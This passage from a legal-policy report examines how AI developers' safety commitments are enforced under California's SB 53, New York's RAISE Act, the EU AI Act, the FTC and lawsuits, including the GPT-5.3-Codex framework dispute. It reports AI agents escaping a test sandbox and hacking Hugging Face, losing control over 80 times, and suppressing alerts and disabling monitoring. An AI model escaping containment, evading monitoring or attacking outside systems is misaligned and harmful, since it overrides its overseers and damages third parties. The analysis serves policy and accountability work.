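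A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. It must publish the new version within 30 days of a material change, with a justification, but nobody has to approve the change or accept the reasons. The developer could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. However, leaving the old version on its website in the meantime might mislead the public.

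A separate clause prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. This is more lenient than the FTC's test, under which an honest mistake can count as deception. But California's ban is not limited to statements that affect consumers' choices, so it could cover a misleading answer to a legislator or a journalist.

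The good-faith exception covers only statements. A developer that honestly misread its own plan might have a defence to a charge of misleading the public, but the text contains no similar defence to a charge of breaking the plan.

Several other duties produce evidence that the attorney general could use. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

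Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The public will see only anonymised summaries of these reports, with the first summary due by January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

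A clause on incident reports in California's law could make nonbinding federal guidance binding. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but it violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standards.

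Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on severity. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. For the biggest developers it is trivial unless a court counts many violations, and the statute has no rule for counting them. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but are not named in the penalty clause.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a customer or campaign group that notices a broken promise can do no more than complain. The attorney general may struggle to learn what happens inside a company, so the Act protects employees who manage these risks if they report violations, and lets them sue a developer that retaliates.

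### New York and the European Union

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*, and New York soon adopted much of it. Like SB 53, the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 required developers to disclose their safety protocols, as O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) pointed out. But it also prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a general duty, like the duty of equal access in the disability cases, so a judge could have applied it regardless of what a developer had promised in its plan.

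Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act drops the prohibition and closely follows California's law. Courts will be able to consider whether a developer kept its promises, but not whether releasing the model was reasonable. The Act differs from California's law in setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creating an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

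The European Union starts from binding duties and uses a voluntary document to explain how to meet them. Under the AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted, lists specific steps for meeting the duties, such as writing a safety and security framework and giving it to the European Commission's AI Office. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

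Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show compliance by other adequate means, whereas signatories can rely on the code. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but it would make it harder for a signatory to show that it had met its statutory duties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. If a company under scrutiny offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can also issue a formal decision that makes the offer binding. Such a decision resembles a consent order and is the Act's most direct way of turning a voluntary commitment into an obligation.

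| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Status of the company's plan | Binding | Binding | Voluntary under the code, but evidence of compliance with binding duties |
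| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who can seek or impose penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
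| Start of enforcement | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

The penalties differ greatly. A company with annual turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made an accusation against OpenAI that could test the law. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, a model could make cyberattacks much easier to carry out on a large scale. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. The watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without a safeguard that the framework required at that level, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes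 watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

The argument was about one table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection "against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment. Misalignment here means that a model acts contrary to its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging research while OpenAI's staff are using it. The safeguards column doesn't make this requirement depend on the model's other capabilities, but the risk column beside it refers to models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

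OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, calls the company's own wording "ambiguous". OpenAI wrote that it had meant to require the safeguard only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence this model did. The company told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the text was ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from April 2025, had also listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" a consequence of High cybersecurity capability.

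The wording favours the Midas Project, because a reader would expect any condition on a safeguard to be in the column that lists safeguards. OpenAI's best argument is that autonomy was always relevant, since another part of the framework lists a model's inability to act autonomously as one way to show that it is safe from misalignment. But on that reading OpenAI still had to show that the model lacked autonomy, and it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use was not yet good enough to support a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

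If the case had gone to court, the good-faith exception might have protected OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but not the company from the charge of breaking its framework. The judge would therefore have had to decide what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 does not specify whether they should do the same with a safety plan. If they do not, companies with vague plans will find it easier to defend themselves.

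No court has decided the point. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53 by early December 2026. (California's suit against OpenAI that November cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws on its first page, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.)

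OpenAI's argument about autonomy became harder to make for later models. In July 2026 two of them, including one it had not released, escaped from a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently working for days without human direction. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). He and other critics also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards.

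The definition of Critical is also open to dispute. A model can meet it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston accepted that the flaws the models exploited to reach Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. The other way is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. This requires a judgement about what counts as new.

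### Whether companies promise less

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to make fewer promises or to word them more vaguely. Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a developer cannot leave out any of the ten subjects the law requires or mislead the public about what it does. Evidence of how well companies kept their promises when nobody could enforce them can help in judging between these arguments.

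Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed the seven original signatories and nine companies that joined later. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether the company used outside red-teamers, and gave each company one point for every indicator its public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

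The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, got 13%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. They averaged 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them received the points automatically because they did not make models that produced either.

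These scores measure only public evidence of compliance. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Still, the study shows that outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. Some promises were also vague even without any threat of enforcement, so making them enforceable could not have made them much vaguer. Wang and colleagues found it hard to judge commitments such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". They gave Meta the point for children because it worked with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

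Companies were also rewriting their safety frameworks before SB 53 became law. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said many of these risks needed society-wide solutions and did not fit its definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category with looser requirements, partly because it could not fully study them without classified information. It also made AI self-improvement a separate tracked risk.

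The same revision gave OpenAI the right to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival. To do so, OpenAI must announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. An outsider could easily check the first condition but would have difficulty checking the other two.

Other revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that stopping alone could leave less careful developers to set the pace. It promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals instead. Anthropic's stated reason for making its policy less demanding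 was competition, not fear of a lawsuit.

The new laws have more visibly affected which document contains a promise. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026. It designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of the framework it wrote under the EU code. OpenAI designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements". Its Preparedness Framework continues to cover practices that go beyond those requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

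OpenAI's legal document has a wider scope than its Preparedness Framework, which shows what a list of required subjects can achieve. The legal document applies to incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The legal document also covers loss of control and brings back manipulation, which the EU code requires signatories to consider. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and sets no capability levels for it.

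The legal document describes its top cybersecurity level in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework uses for Critical, but omits the promise to halt development. OpenAI instead commits to applying "appropriate" safeguards and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The legal document also does not list the misalignment safeguard from the Codex dispute beside its cybersecurity levels. OpenAI has therefore kept some of its most specific promises outside the document it regards as binding.

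The attorney general might not accept this division. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits that description too. OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI’s practices". Even if only one is binding, the ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk applies to both. A company could lawfully drop a voluntary promise to halt development, but it could not keep advertising the promise after abandoning it.

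OpenAI's conduct that summer suggests that a voluntary framework can still influence a company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, disclosed that Astra, a model in development, might have reached Critical. The company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, while some work on Astra continued under stricter security. Critics could object that this was less than a halt, but the Preparedness Framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, not until it has finished building them, so the company could argue that its new security rules were enough. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework to cover training more fully, so a stricter version may follow.

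There is only limited evidence so far that making promises enforceable weakens them. Developers loosened some commitments before the law applied to them, but they gave reasons other than the law. Legal minimums have widened what the plans cover but have done much less to make the promises demanding, and companies seem to be putting their more ambitious promises in separate documents. But SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and a first penalty could change what companies are willing to write.

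Some states reward companies that follow an outside standard. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* surveys these laws. Texas gives developers and businesses that use AI a defence if they comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognised framework. Colorado's original AI Act, which concerned discrimination, required businesses using high-risk systems to have a risk management programme based on NIST's framework, the international standard ISO 42001 or an equivalent. It also offered a defence for following one of these. A state working group later proposed removing these references to outside standards.

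Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further by protecting companies from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system in line with "industry best practices" and give the state attorney general a data sheet describing its training data, foreseeable risks and test results. Ball favours this kind of exchange. But best practice may be undemanding in a young industry whose largest companies mostly define it. NIST's framework has a similar limitation, since it mainly describes how to organise risk management and does not set a level of risk at which a company must stop.

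SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so a developer can follow its own safety framework exactly and still face a negligence suit from someone its model has injured.

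## Suits and investigations over AI safety promises

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, after its models hacked into Hugging Face that July. SB 53 had been in force for six months at the time of the hack, but Bonta relied on much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. His case is the most important test so far of whether a court will hold an AI developer to its public statements about safety.

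### California's suit against OpenAI

The incident began in a test environment that was supposed to isolate OpenAI's experimental models from the internet. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

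The complaint's caption cites two laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). The other, a section of the Civil Code, lets public officials ask a court to end a public nuisance, which in California means something harmful or obstructive that affects a considerable number of people. The caption does not name SB 53, but the state can still rely on it, because a violation of almost any other statute can show that a practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. The state can also win without proving a violation of SB 53.

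The Unfair Competition Law gives enforcers some advantages that SB 53 does not. It is not limited to catastrophic risks, and it has no exception for false statements made in good faith. A statement counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on it.

The state says OpenAI misled people about monitoring and containment. OpenAI had said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, isolated computing environments that would stop them from doing damage outside. According to the complaint, it assured the public that the tests were strictly controlled and took place "with constant oversight". The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards in its experiments, though it uses those safeguards in its public models. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs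 in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has since told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Breaking an internal policy can help show that a public assurance was false, even though a policy that nobody outside the company has read cannot itself mislead the public. Eli Lilly, for example, undermined its general promise of privacy by neglecting its written security procedures.

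These assurances support a deception claim better than most of the commitments that AI developers have made jointly. They describe what OpenAI was doing at the time, so the state could use the company's logs and test records to show that they were false, and it need not prove what the company intended to do later. But "robust" and "secure" are matters of degree, and a sandbox that fails once was not necessarily insecure when OpenAI described it. More than 80 failures are harder to explain, although their significance depends on how serious they were and how many tests OpenAI ran.

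OpenAI could argue that it was taking part in a public debate about AI, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike tried this argument after Marc Kasky, a California resident, accused it of lying about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Some of Nike's statements were in press releases and letters to university officials. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Kasky because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to sell its products. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false. The precedent is useful to Bonta because OpenAI, like Nike, was describing how it makes its product rather than what the product does.

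The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance because they could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The claim rests on a general duty, like those courts enforced in the accessibility cases, but the limits of this duty are much less certain. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Four years later Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. Bonta also has to connect OpenAI's testing to a danger to the public at large, although the best-documented harm was to particular companies and organisations. His announcement,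 *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, the state seeks an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 communications. If a judge similarly counted each misleading assurance OpenAI delivered to a customer, the total would soon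 exceed anything available under SB 53 for a handful of violations.

The injunction may matter more than the money. A judge could not tell what an order to test models "safely" required, and a court vacated the FTC's order against LabMD for the same defect. OpenAI's recent promises could supply the missing detail. In August it said that it was "creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access, and further controlling access to model weights", according to Holtzclaw. It also promised to spend more computing power on monitoring models' written reasoning. A judge or a settlement could turn each promise into a requirement with a test and a date, as courts in the accessibility cases used an optional technical standard to specify a remedy. OpenAI would struggle to argue that measures it had itself announced were impractical.

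OpenAI said publicly that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. This response may appeal to a jury's sense of fairness, but it is a weak legal defence. Under the rule in the tugboat case, a whole industry can be careless. Rivals' problems also don't affect whether OpenAI described its own sandboxes accurately.

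Disclosure is a harder issue for both sides. Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports, including one in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The state also cites the company's long record of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that it could have foreseen this one. But the state accuses OpenAI of secrecy too. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the court punishes the disclosures and not the secrecy, other developers will conclude that they should publish less.

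### Other states and private groups

Before California responded, fifteen attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August 2026. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they said that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records and not to punish employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop any evaluation that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run such tests responsibly. The letter cannot compel OpenAI to do any of this, but the attorneys general warned that a court could penalise the company for losing evidence. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took the questions seriously, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

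Alabama went further that month and issued a subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The state aims to find out whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe broke state consumer laws, according to Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The sixteen requests in Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) cover the safety measures in the test, OpenAI's policies for overseeing evaluations, other intrusions, and every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing.

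None of the sixteen requests covers OpenAI's advertising or public safety commitments. That is odd in a deception investigation, which needs a statement or omission that misled somebody. Alabama's lawyers can find the published commitments themselves, and they could use the internal policies to test those commitments. They may also be planning to argue that the conduct was unconscionable, which the Act also prohibits and which might not require a false statement.

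Bonta had opened his own investigation by early September. At the end of that month, his office served a subpoena and said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He was looking "very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). OpenAI meanwhile asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

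At least eight other states had sued OpenAI by then over ChatGPT's effects on its users, particularly children. Florida's suit of June 2026 also names Altman as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's complaint relies on the state's deceptive practices act and on judge-made law. It has ten counts and accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as reliable and suitable for children when it knew otherwise, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Materiality is easier to prove in Florida's case than in California's, because a parent deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT would obviously care whether it was safe for children, while a subscriber may not care how OpenAI isolates a research model that nobody can buy.

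Private groups have also sued. On 29 September a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group argues OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group also cites a statute, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. The computer crime claim requires unauthorized access to a computer, but not a broken promise. However, the law gives the right to sue to the computer's owner, and the nonprofit was not the one OpenAI's agents hacked.

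Four advocacy groups filed a more ambitious suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Like Bonta, they are suing under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta says OpenAI's reassurances were false, whereas Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accepts the companies' warnings as true. It quotes Altman and other executives on the chance that AI will end in catastrophe, and argues that companies that believe this and admit they cannot reliably control their systems should not continue.

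Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, as private plaintiffs have had to do since 2004. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it allowed a doctors' association to count staff time spent responding to an insurer's policy as a loss. Even if the groups meet that test, they are asking a judge to stop an industry's research without a statute or an accepted standard for when it should stop. Milieudefensie could cite a scientific consensus on global emissions, but the Dutch appeal court still would not set a figure for one company.

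### The Federal Trade Commission

When seven companies announced their White House commitments, the first made jointly, in July 2023, some lawyers argued that the FTC could enforce them under federal deception law. They reasoned that the companies had made public promises about their products, that several had repeated them on their own websites, and that a company that broke one could be misleading its customers. The argument is right in principle, and the FTC had already enforced voluntary declarations of compliance with Safe Harbor on the same theory.

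The 2023 commitments were themselves hard to enforce. The clearest was the companies' promise to publish a report on each significant new public model, and Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 shows how a dispute over it might go. Google published its first report on the model about three weeks after people could start using it, and explained that the earlier release was experimental. The FTC would have had to show that a reasonable customer understood the promise to cover experimental releases, that three weeks mattered, and that the delay was likely to affect somebody's choice of model. The agency does not appear to have brought a case over any of the 2023 commitments.

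The Federal Trade Commission has acted against smaller companies that made false claims about AI. In 2024 it charged Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools and other customers, with exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons. It also accused IntelliVision of falsely claiming that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. Both companies settled. Each had made a testable claim to buyers about a product it was selling. Promises about how a developer will manage catastrophic risk usually lack at least one of these features.

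On 15 October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its demand for testimony became public on 26 October. The agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

An investigation can give an enforcer evidence that outsiders lack when they try to judge a safety promise, such as internal test results and messages about whether a safeguard was working. The FTC could use this evidence in a deception case or, if it found no broken promise, argue that poor containment was itself an unfair practice, as it argued about Wyndham's data security. An unfairness claim might suit a case about an escaped model better, because the people whose systems the model enters have usually never read the developer's promises and cannot avoid the injury.

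The FTC's other project concerns the answers that AI models give. A December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to explain how its ban on deception applies to AI models, and when that ban overrides state laws requiring developers to alter truthful outputs. In July 2026 the FTC issued a draft policy statement on steered outputs, answers that a developer has deliberately pushed in a particular direction, but even the final version will only be guidance.

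The draft could nevertheless affect safety commitments. Some developers publish detailed accounts of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. If hidden steering can be deceptive, publishing such an account is a good defence, but it also gives an enforcer a list of claims to compare with the model's answers.

This approach faces strong objections. Nearly all safety training steers outputs, for instance by teaching a model to refuse questions about making weapons, so a broad theory of deception could make developers nervous about doing it. The theory also works badly when people disagree about which answer is true. A state may require a change because it thinks the original output was biased or wrong, and calling the changed output deceptive assumes that the state was mistaken. An agency that spends its effort on political slant, which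 is hard to measure, also has less left for claims about testing and containment, which it could check.

### A safety promise put to the deception test

One sentence in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how much an enforcer would have to prove. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls suitable for that level. This public promise is among the most demanding in any developer's framework.

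The FTC would first need to show that the sentence in OpenAI's safety framework was likely to mislead consumers. Most people who use ChatGPT have never opened the framework. Legislators and safety researchers have read it closely, but not as customers. The consumers most likely to have been misled are companies and public bodies that buy access to OpenAI's models, since many of them review a supplier's safety documents before buying. The case would be much stronger if OpenAI's sales staff had sent them the framework or cited it in a bid.

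A reasonable customer might well take "halt" to mean that work stops until the safeguards are in place. OpenAI could answer that the text requires only that it has specified them. Deception law may prove stricter than SB 53 on this point, because it makes a company liable if any reasonable reading of its statement is false. An ambiguity like the one in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore count against OpenAI. The FTC would still have to persuade a judge that the broader reading was reasonable for a professional buyer with the full text available.

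The FTC would presume that the promise is material, meaning that it matters to customers, because it is express and concerns safety. OpenAI could rebut that presumption. A customer who pays for one model receives the same service whether or not OpenAI halts work on another, and most of the people the promise protects are not customers. OpenAI could offer evidence that buyers choose on price and performance and never ask about a halt.

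The FTC could respond with a survey of buyers, or with procurement questionnaires in which buyers ask about safety frameworks. A hospital might reasonably avoid a supplier it thought reckless, if only because an accident could interrupt the service or put the supplier out of business. Customers also care about how companies treat other people, as Nike evidently believed when it defended its factories. Still, the FTC would need evidence of this element, which it could assume in most privacy cases.

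**What would prove it false.** The sentence concerns future conduct, so the most likely claim is that OpenAI abandoned the promise and left it on its website. To prove that, an enforcer would need four things:

- the version of the framework in force at the time
- test results, or a decision by OpenAI's staff, placing a particular model at Critical
- records showing that development of that model continued
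- the absence, on that date, of any specified safeguards for the Critical level

The second item is the hardest to obtain. OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical. In August 2026 it said only that Astra might be, and by then it had paused some training and written new security rules. On those facts, a claim based on this sentence would probably fail. The claim would be much stronger if the FTC's document demands produced a message, written before the pause, in which OpenAI's own safety staff concluded that the model was Critical.

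The comparison helps explain California's choice of statements. OpenAI's assurance that it kept its experiments under "constant oversight" does not depend on a threshold that the company controls, and a gap in the monitoring records would contradict it. That makes the assurance far easier to enforce than the promise to halt, although the promise is far more important for safety.

### Founding promises, conditions and investors

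OpenAI's oldest promise is its mission to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and it added a for-profit arm in 2019. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had donated tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had betrayed the mission for commercial gain. By then Musk owned a competitor, xAI. On 18 May 2026 the court dismissed his claims because he had filed them too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

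The result shows how hard it can be to enforce a broad promise that a company departs from gradually. The time limit for suing normally starts when the plaintiff learns, or should have learned, of the breach. OpenAI had openly created its for-profit arm five years before Musk sued. But if he had sued immediately, OpenAI could have argued that the nonprofit was still in control and nothing had yet gone wrong.

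A donor is also an unusual person to enforce a charity's purpose. In the United States, that job belongs mainly to state attorneys general, and California's has ten years to sue over a charitable trust. This role gave Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, considerable power when OpenAI decided to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. Both attorneys general reviewed the plan, and that September they wrote jointly to OpenAI's board with concerns about how its products affected users, especially children, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

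The two attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025, subject to conditions. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions and stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes California's agreement as binding.

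OpenAI already had a safety committee, which it could have abolished. In negotiations, it accepted a legal obligation to keep one because it wanted approval for something else. No statute requires a frontier developer to have a committee with these powers, and OpenAI's competitors have no such agreement. Critics of regulation by litigation could object, as they usually do, that the public had little part in the agreement, but the attorneys general were supervising a charity's assets, which is a long-accepted part of their work.

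The conditions are also difficult for outsiders to enforce. A coalition of nonprofits has asked Bonta to check whether OpenAI is keeping them, citing evidence from a lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit status (Economic Security Project), but it cannot compel him to act. The committee's power to stop a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped during testing. Bonta could more usefully ask whether the committee had examined OpenAI's testing practices, which it also has the authority to review, and what it did about any problems it found. His complaint names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants, although its caption cites consumer and nuisance law, not the agreement.

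Investors may become more powerful plaintiffs as AI developers sell shares to the public. A company must first file a registration statement, and if that document contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. For later statements, they must show intent or recklessness. Materiality is also simpler to show than in a consumer case. Investors have good reason to care whether a developer follows its safety framework, even if subscribers don't, because a breach could lead to a ruinous lawsuit or an order to stop selling the product.

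Companies protect themselves by disclosing risks at length. Irreplaceable Education Fund notes that Anthropic, in its amended registration statement of November 2026, warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry might be able to cover. An investor who read that could not easily complain of being misled about the danger. But a warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that one had. A developer would be open to the same claim if it told investors that its models "could" escape from testing when they had already done so dozens of times.

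## Injury suits against AI developers

Someone injured by an AI system can use the developer's safety commitments in court as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, even without having known about them before the injury. To win a negligence suit, the claimant must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damage that the law compensates. A published safety framework can help either side at each of these steps.

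Families have filed dozens of suits over injuries they attribute to chatbots, but as of early December 2026 no jury or appeals court appears to have decided whether an AI developer was liable for one. Trial judges have made some preliminary rulings, but none seems to have used a developer's own commitment as the standard for reasonable care.

### Garcia and the duty of care

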